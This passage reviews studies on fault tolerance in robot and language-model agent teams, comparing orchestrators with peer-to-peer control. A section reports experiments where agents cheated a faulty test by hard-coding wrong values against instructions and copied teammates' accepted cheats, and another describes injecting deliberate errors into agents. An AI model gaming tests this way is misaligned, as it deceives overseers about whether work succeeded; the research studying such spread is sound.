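Centralised training can make a team fragile because agents learn what to expect from one another, and these expectations fail when a teammate changes its behaviour. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three simulated agents to chase a target while staying within radio range of one another. The team completed 87% of its tasks when every agent worked, but only 38% when one agent failed at the fifth step. In one recorded run, the other two came near the target and then wandered around the same spot until it escaped.

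Shi and colleagues' remedy combines insulation with compensation. They train the team with random agents failing at random times, and mark a failed agent in the others' inputs. An attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each input, then controls how much the other agents use the failed agent's information. In one test, a failed agent was carrying something valuable that only agent 2 could recover. Agent 2's network gave nearly all its attention to the failed agent until agent 2 reached it, then returned its attention to the target. In another test, where the failed agent no longer mattered, the critics used in training shifted their attention away from it.

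This method worked better overall than training on faults without attention or preparing agents for hostile behaviour by others. However, Shi and colleagues tested it only on teams of three, and the system identified the failed agent for the healthy ones, which robots in the field often cannot do for themselves.

Training with random faults is inefficient because many of them strike when little is at stake. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds a learning component called the Switcher, which decides when an agent should malfunction and which one. The Switcher is trained to minimise the team's reward, but it incurs a fixed penalty for each fault. A high penalty limits it to the most damaging faults, while a penalty near zero lets it benefit from causing faults everywhere, which makes the team too cautious. In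 a simulated road network, the Switcher concentrated its faults at junctions, entrances and exits.

When agents malfunctioned in testing, teams that had practised with the Switcher earned 11% more in the road network than teams using the same algorithm without it, and 45% more in a foraging task. In StarCraft, the gain was 115% for a team of three but only 9% for a team of eight, which suggests that larger teams could already cope with losing one member. Practising with carefully chosen faults also prepared teams better than practising with randomly timed ones.

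Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, found no consistent benefit from practising with faults. They trained simulated drones to collect data from up to 36 sensors on the ground. Some policies practised with drones that crashed for good during a mission, and others did not. All of them completed about 99% of their missions, whether or not drones crashed in the test. Training on teams of different sizes, from one drone to eight, did help. A policy trained only with teams of five failed more often as crashes became more likely, while one trained on varying teams kept succeeding.

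Lamenza and colleagues' results probably differ from those of Mguni and colleagues because the two studies tested different faults. A crashed drone disappears from the others' observations at once, and the remaining drones have already trained in smaller teams. The malfunctioning agents in Mguni and colleagues' tests stay in the team and do the wrong thing, and training in smaller teams does not prepare the other agents for that. Lamenza and colleagues also assumed perfect communication. They trained each policy only once, so small differences between their policies may be due to chance.

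Teams can learn to manage without a teammate by practising without information about it. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) randomly split a StarCraft team into two groups at the start of each training game. They hid the observations that told each group most about the other, and sometimes replaced the agents' actions with ones that disrupted cooperation. With one random unit disabled after training, the team won 88% of eight-against-eight battles and 89% of ten-against-ten battles. Most other training methods did much worse with units missing.

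Practice with missing information prepared the team for a missing member better than practice with false information did. In the eight-unit battle, replacing the hidden observations with zeros led to the 88% figure, adding random noise led to 78%, and deliberately distorting them led to 39%. The agents also learned to compensate, for example by sending a healthier unit forward when a weakened one came under attack.

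### An experiment that breaks the coordinator

Zhao and colleagues disabled an arm, and Gagliardi and Seminara disabled suckers, but the central controller always worked in both studies. Their results therefore show how each arrangement copes with a broken member, but not what happens when the coordinator fails, which is the main danger of central control. Other comparisons leave the same gap. In *On Mobile Ad Hoc Networks for Coverage of Partially Observable Worlds* (2025), central planners succeeded far more often than most decentralised methods at spreading a mobile radio network over an area. The paper argues that decentralised systems are more robust to controller failure, but its scoring does not reward that robustness, so it does not measure the advantage.

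A fair experiment could run the ten-robot warehouse in simulation under five arrangements: one dispatcher, a dispatcher with a backup, a dispatcher whose robots can fall back on their own policies, two groups with a coordinator each, and ten separate policies. Each would face the same faults, starting at random moments and lasting for a few seconds, for several minutes or until the end of the run:

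- one robot stops in an aisle;
- one robot reports false positions;
- the coordinator goes silent;
- the coordinator sends its moves several ticks late;
- the coordinator works from a false picture of the floor.

*DynaHMRC* (2026) reports an example of the last fault. The central coordinator of a team of different types of robots wrongly concluded that the task was almost complete and repeatedly told the robots to wait. When it later tried to recover, it told an arm to pick up a fork that the arm could not find. This is a single case, but it suggests measuring how long a team acts on a false belief as well as how long it stands still.

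The arrangements would need equal amounts of training, with and without practice faults, and equally careful tuning. Li and colleagues found that training settings, such as the learning rate, affected results more than the choice of algorithm did in 9 of 18 tasks. They also recommend measuring how well a team performs during a disturbance separately from how well it recovers afterwards, for example when a dispatcher restarts without its records.

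An operator could then combine the results with the fault rates of its own equipment. If fault $k$ is present for a fraction $f_k$ of the time and costs a share $\ell_k$ of the team's output, the expected loss is roughly

$$L = \sum_k f_k\, \ell_k,$$

as long as faults rarely overlap.

The crawler gives a rough idea of what such a calculation might show. Suppose one sucker is failing a tenth of the time. The crawler then averages a speed of 98 with separately controlled suckers, and about 116 with a single centre while that centre works. If the whole crawler stops whenever the centre fails, the centre could be out of action about 15% of the time before the average speed fell to 98. By that measure, even a fairly unreliable coordinator would be worth having. But an average hides stoppages of the whole team, so the experiment should also report the longest stoppage and the number of robots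 it affects.

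## Central and peer-to-peer control among language-model agents

When the crawler's control centre fails, the crawler visibly stops. A team of language-model agents more often keeps going and delivers a wrong answer. One agent misreads a document or makes up a figure, and the next agent builds on it. The dispute about putting an orchestrator in charge of such a team is therefore mainly about errors. Advocates say that an orchestrator contains errors because it can check each worker's answer before using it. Critics say that a mistake in the orchestrator's own plan reaches every worker.

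### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with teams in the four usual layouts: independent, central, peer-to-peer and hybrid. In independent teams, a final step joined three workers' answers without comparing them. In central teams, an orchestrator directed three workers for up to five rounds, and in peer-to-peer teams, three agents debated for three rounds.

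The later version of the paper covers 260 combinations of arrangement, benchmark and model, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts. The table gives the single agent's success rate on five of the six benchmarks, and the percentage change from that rate for three kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Central | Peer-to-peer | Independent |
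|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

The task mattered far more than the choice between central and peer-to-peer control. On financial analysis, central teams succeeded 63.1% of the time and peer-to-peer teams 60.9%, a difference of about one of the 50 questions each team answered. On web browsing, peer-to-peer teams led by about three tasks in 100. On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, central teams did 19.2% worse than a single agent. Averaged over all six benchmarks with equal weight, the single agent succeeded 45.5% of the time and the central team about 44%.

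Financial questions suit a team because they split into parts. In one run, the orchestrator gave regulatory news to one worker, company filings to another and the effects on operations to a third, then combined their findings. A single agent that went through the same sources in order did not examine any of them in depth. The Minecraft tasks have steps that depend on one another. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A central team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate workers, although the first two jobs did not need their own, and used its budget on messages about a three-step task.

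Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents brings little once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The office tasks are a mild exception, since the single agent solved 62.9% and peer-to-peer teams still gained. The statistical support is also weaker than the conclusion suggests, because the regression term for this effect is no longer significant (p = 0.105) after an adjustment for having only six benchmarks. The threshold did predict the results well on the two benchmarks they added later. It is a reasonable rule of thumb and fits the advice in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) to start with the simplest pattern that could work.

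### What coordination costs

Kim and colleagues report that central teams used 285% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than a single agent, peer-to-peer teams 263% more and hybrid teams 515% more. But these percentages match the increases in reasoning turns, which averaged 7.2 for a single agent, 27.7 for central teams, 26.1 for peer-to-peer teams and 44.3 for hybrid teams.

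Kim and colleagues report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for a single agent and 21.5 for a central team. Since the two succeeded about equally often, the central team must have used about 3.1 times as many tokens. The same calculation gives 2.9 times for peer-to-peer teams and 4.8 times for hybrid ones. These ratios are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that every arrangement had the same budget of reasoning tokens, unless the extra tokens went into messages and repeated instructions.

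On either measure, an orchestrator and a debate among three peers used nearly the same resources. Combining the two used much more and did not raise the average success rate.

### What the error figures measure

People who argue for orchestrators often cite Kim and colleagues' finding that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold in peer-to-peer teams and 4.4-fold in central teams. In the paper's table of these metrics, the single agent fails 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. The 17.2-fold figure therefore cannot mean that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent.

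The figures are trace-level estimates. Kim and colleagues analysed the tokens in the records of each run to estimate how much extra work came from failures of coordination. For wrong answers they use a separate, task-level factor:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{share of tasks the team fails}}{\text{share of tasks a single agent fails}}.$$

They put this factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from the average success rates in the same table, it is 1.18 for independent teams, 1.01 for central teams and 0.98 for peer-to-peer teams. By that measure, orchestrators and debating peers kept errors at about the level of a single agent, and only the independent teams, which had no checking, did clearly worse.

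The trace-level factor did not significantly predict performance either (p = 0.658). It did interact with task difficulty, as a larger factor went with worse results on tasks where a single agent already did well. But Kim and colleagues assigned one value of the factor to each arrangement and used it on every benchmark. With only five values, a regression can't easily separate the effect of the spread of errors from the other differences between the arrangements.

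The breakdown of errors by type is better evidence that checking works. Single agents left out facts they had already established at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%. The rate was 8.3% in teams with an orchestrator, 11.2% among debating peers and 24.1% in independent teams. Central teams also contradicted themselves less often than peer-to-peer teams (9.1% against 11.5%). Hybrid teams misunderstood messages or made clashing assignments at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for central teams.

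These results come from 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken. When Kim and colleagues repeated the web-browsing test with three later models, central and peer-to-peer teams tied when using GPT-5.2, peer-to-peer teams did better with Gemini 3.0 Pro (50% against 44%), and central teams did better with Gemini 3.0 Flash (48% against 40%). The main experiments used three workers, and a side test used up to nine agents. The study measured how well orchestrators catch workers' errors, but it did not deliberately make an orchestrator fail to see how the team would perform.

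Larger teams don't obviously need a leader. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), swarms of agents spent 12 hours building a web game. One prompt named an agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, another prescribed roles, and a third only told the agents to form teams. The games were bad under all three prompts, with little difference between them. This is weak evidence against orchestrators, because a title in a prompt gives an agent no power to check or block the others' work.

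### One faulty worker

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) deliberately made agents faulty. One method rewrote an agent's instructions so that it introduced errors that were hard to spot. Another altered a fifth of the lines or sentences in each message the agent sent. The other agents were not told that a teammate was faulty. The researchers tested six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on coding, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts.

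Teams with a higher-level agent above a group of workers lost 5.5% of their performance. Flat teams, where all agents talk to one another, lost 10.5%, and chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, lost 23.7%. The order was the same for both models and both methods, but the sizes of the losses are less certain because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the teams with a higher-level agent.

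Huang and colleagues think these teams did best because the agent at the top sees several answers to the same question. In one system, two agents debate and a judge decides, so the judge can compare a wrong answer from one debater with a different answer from the other. This protection requires more than one worker to do the same job, so an orchestrator that gives each worker a different job doesn't have it.

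Checking also worked in teams without a supervising agent. In a chain of three agents that wrote code, a faulty coder cut the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%. Telling every agent to challenge what it received, which requires no central component, raised the rate to 70.7%, recovering more than four fifths of the loss. An inspector alone, a central component that read and corrected every message, raised it to 74.4%, and the two methods together raised it to 75.0%.

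Another fault-injection study found the reverse order. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which summarises the study, flat teams kept 53% of their task success when messages between agents went wrong, while hierarchies and chains kept about 3%. In the flat teams, correct evidence could arrive by another path. The two findings probably differ because the faults were in different places. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, one worker was wrong but the others' answers still reached the top intact, whereas a hierarchy with unreliable messages may have no second route for correct evidence. In the message-fault study's 29,000 runs, 21% of failures gave no immediate sign, so an agent at the top often could not have known that it needed to check.

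### When the orchestrator's plan is wrong

Several authors warn about orchestrator failure without measuring the risk. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for building personal agents, argues that errors in an orchestrator's decisions reach all the workers before anyone can detect them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says an orchestrator's failure has a "larger blast radius" than a worker's, but treats the choice of layout as a hypothesis to test.

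In a small test on coding tasks, Huang and colleagues introduced faults into either the agent that hands out the work or the agent that does it. In a two-agent team, the success rate was 25.3% with a faulty instructor and 29.3% with a faulty assistant. In a chain modelled on a software company, it was 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer. Faults in the agent that hands out the work did more harm in both teams, but the differences were seven or eight problems out of 164, and neither team had an orchestrator that saw every worker's results.

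*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) examined which agents caused failures in four kinds of task, including research and web browsing. Individual workers accounted for 32.4% of the failures, and the orchestrator for most of the rest. This supports the view that errors concentrate in the orchestrator, at least where one agent makes the plan. But the orchestrator has the hard job of dividing up the task, which a peer-to-peer team must also do, and the analysis does not show that peers do it better.

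Kim and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction. They built web-browsing teams from a strong and a weak model of the same family. In all three families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers, by 21% to 19%, 42% to 37%, and 23% to 18%. The gaps are small, and a weaker orchestrator is a milder fault than one that gives out a false plan. Still, if the orchestrator's quality decided everything, the teams with strong orchestrators should have done better.

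A rough calculation shows how an orchestrator can contain errors and concentrate them at the same time. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose each of three workers gets its part of a task wrong 20% of the time, independently, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the answer. Without any checks, the team fails

$$1 - 0.8^3 = 48.8\%$$

of the time. An orchestrator that catches 80% of the mistakes leaves each worker's part wrong only 4% of the time, so the team fails 11.5% of the time if the plan is sound. If the plan is wrong with probability $p$, the whole answer is wrong, and the failure rate becomes

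$$p + (1-p) \times 0.115.$$

Suppose three peers check one another, catch 60% of the mistakes and need no shared plan. They would fail 22.1% of the time. The orchestrator does better than these peers only if its plan is wrong less than about 12% of the time, but it does better than unchecked workers if its plan is wrong less than about 42% of the time. None of these studies measured both how often plans are wrong and how many mistakes each kind of team catches on the same task, so we don't know which kind of team fails less often in practice.

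Replicating the orchestrator, as warehouses can do with dispatchers, protects only against crashes. In *PANDA* (2026), an orchestrator saves its progress to one or more peers, and a peer that detects a crash restarts the task from the last saved point under a new orchestrator. If the saved progress includes a bad plan, the new orchestrator starts with the same plan.

### Cheating that spreads without an orchestrator

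Agents without a central controller can also copy one another's mistakes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code written only to pass a test. Agents could fail the test, report it, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong value needed to pass. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated.

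In teams of four and 16, the agents could read a shared file with each teammate's code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Several other models also copied the cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 of its trials.

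These teams had no orchestrator, but they shared a record and a check, and the check was wrong. The label alone affected how often agents copied a cheat. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record had accepted it. An orchestrator that approves a bad solution and passes it on might do similar harm, though Vaid did not test one.

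A better check alone did not stop cheating from spreading. Vaid replaced the automatic label with an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers who then read them cheated anyway. Under a strict star layout, workers would see only what they receive from the orchestrator, which could hold back a rejected solution. Vaid leaves it to future research whether removing rejected work would stop the spread.

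In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12%.

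The spread of cheating depended on the problem as well as on the links between agents. On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, although those networks also had a planted cheater. The 44% is therefore an example of what can happen when cheating spreads, not a general rate for peer-to-peer teams.

Agents built on one model can also make the same mistakes without copying each other, so the shared model is a source of common-cause failure. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new line of development the same name. In another test, agents that managed job queues flooded a shared system with 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. Anthropic suggests a partly centralised remedy in which agents agree on rules in a central forum.

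### Architecture or access to information

Ao and colleagues argued in 2026 that most comparisons of language-model teams confuse better coordination with access to more information, according to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. For example, if a team reads 40 web pages and a single agent reads ten, the team may give better answers because it coordinates well or because it read 30 more pages. A difference in results does not reveal the effect of the arrangement if the arrangements also differ in their tools, the documents they retrieve or the length of their transcripts.

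The objection partly applies to Kim and colleagues' study. They held tools and prompts constant and say they matched budgets, but their settings allowed a single agent ten steps per task and an orchestrator's three workers up to 45 in total. Part of the 80.8% gain on financial analysis may therefore come from more searching. The comparison between central and peer-to-peer teams is less affected, because both types of team took nearly the same number of turns.

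In Anthropic's bug-hunting experiment, a swarm of 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 software vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned to one place in the code, found 21 with 6.5 million. The swarm found about three times as many per token, but it could search anywhere, and about half of its finds were outside the directories that the separate agents had searched. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability.

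Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to hold information constant by running five arrangements with the same model, tools and prompt template. They asked each arrangement for probabilities on 100 prediction markets that had settled after the model's training data ended, and the agents could not search the web. No difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With only 100 questions, the test could have missed moderate effects. The agents also had little reason to coordinate, since copies of one model without search have almost no private information to share.

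When agents hold different facts, a single decision-maker that receives all the facts has a clear advantage. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, proved that voting and debate can never provide more information than the members' private information combined. This matches the inclusion argument for the warehouse dispatcher. Language-model groups can fall far short of that limit. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents so that the facts they had in common pointed to the wrong choice. Groups built on its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups built on other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

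The test favours central control only if the central agent receives all the information. An orchestrator that reads short summaries from its workers could miss the decisive fact, just as the group did.

### Peers with explicit responsibilities

One reason that peers lose track of facts and failures is that nobody has the job of following them up. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, assign that job without a central orchestrator. Their method, RCM, works through commitments between pairs of agents:

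1. An agent that needs help proposes a task to another agent, with a test for completion and limits on permissions and resources.
2. The second agent accepts, declines or negotiates. If it accepts, it must do the work and report any important change.
3. The first agent stays responsible for the task that it handed over. It monitors progress and checks the evidence before it closes the commitment.
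4. If the work fails, the first agent can end the commitment and find someone else.

An agent that accepts a task can in turn delegate parts of it, so each agent acts as an orchestrator for the work it delegates. No agent needs to see the whole plan.

Nguyen and colleagues tested RCM on two benchmarks of practical computer tasks, Claw-Eval and Claw-Eval-Live. They divided the tools randomly among the agents so that no agent could finish a task alone. The table gives average scores for teams built on GPT-5.4 and on Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. AgentVerse and AutoGen, which use designed roles, represent central coordination in the paper. The last two teams in the table are peer-to-peer.

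| Team | Claw-Eval, GPT-5.4 | Claw-Eval-Live, GPT-5.4 | Claw-Eval, Qwen3-4B | Claw-Eval-Live, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCM | 72.8 | 79.4 | 63.0 | 61.4 |
| AgentVerse | 66.5 | 71.9 | 44.3 | 57.3 |
| AutoGen | 54.0 | 70.8 | 36.0 | 35.1 |
| MAS-Broadcast | 50.5 | 64.4 | 35.7 | 40.2 |
| AgentNet | 49.1 | 50.0 | 36.4 | 48.5 |

RCM also handled failed tool calls better. With GPT-5.4 on Claw-Eval, its agents changed course after 99% of the failures, and 67% of those changes solved or got round the problem. They therefore dealt with about two thirds of the failures, compared with about 46% for AutoGen and 39% for AgentVerse. The lead held in teams of up to 16 agents.

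The older peer-to-peer teams in the table did worse than AgentVerse in every column, so removing the orchestrator did not help by itself. RCM's performance depended heavily on its explicit duties. Its score on Claw-Eval fell from 72.8 to 50.4 without the duties for the agent that accepts a task, and to 60.4 without those for the agent that delegates it.

Part of RCM's lead may come from access to information, since it normally gives every agent the task at the start. When only the most suitable agent received the task, RCM's score fell to 61.5, below AgentVerse's. The test also covered only tool failures with an explicit error message, which are easier to catch than a wrong answer that looks right, and every agent kept working.

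In about a third of the runs that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, the team organised itself around one specialist or one agent that delegated to the rest. If this central agent stopped partway through, the agent that had given it the task could replace it, but the replacement would need to learn which subtasks were still under way. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.
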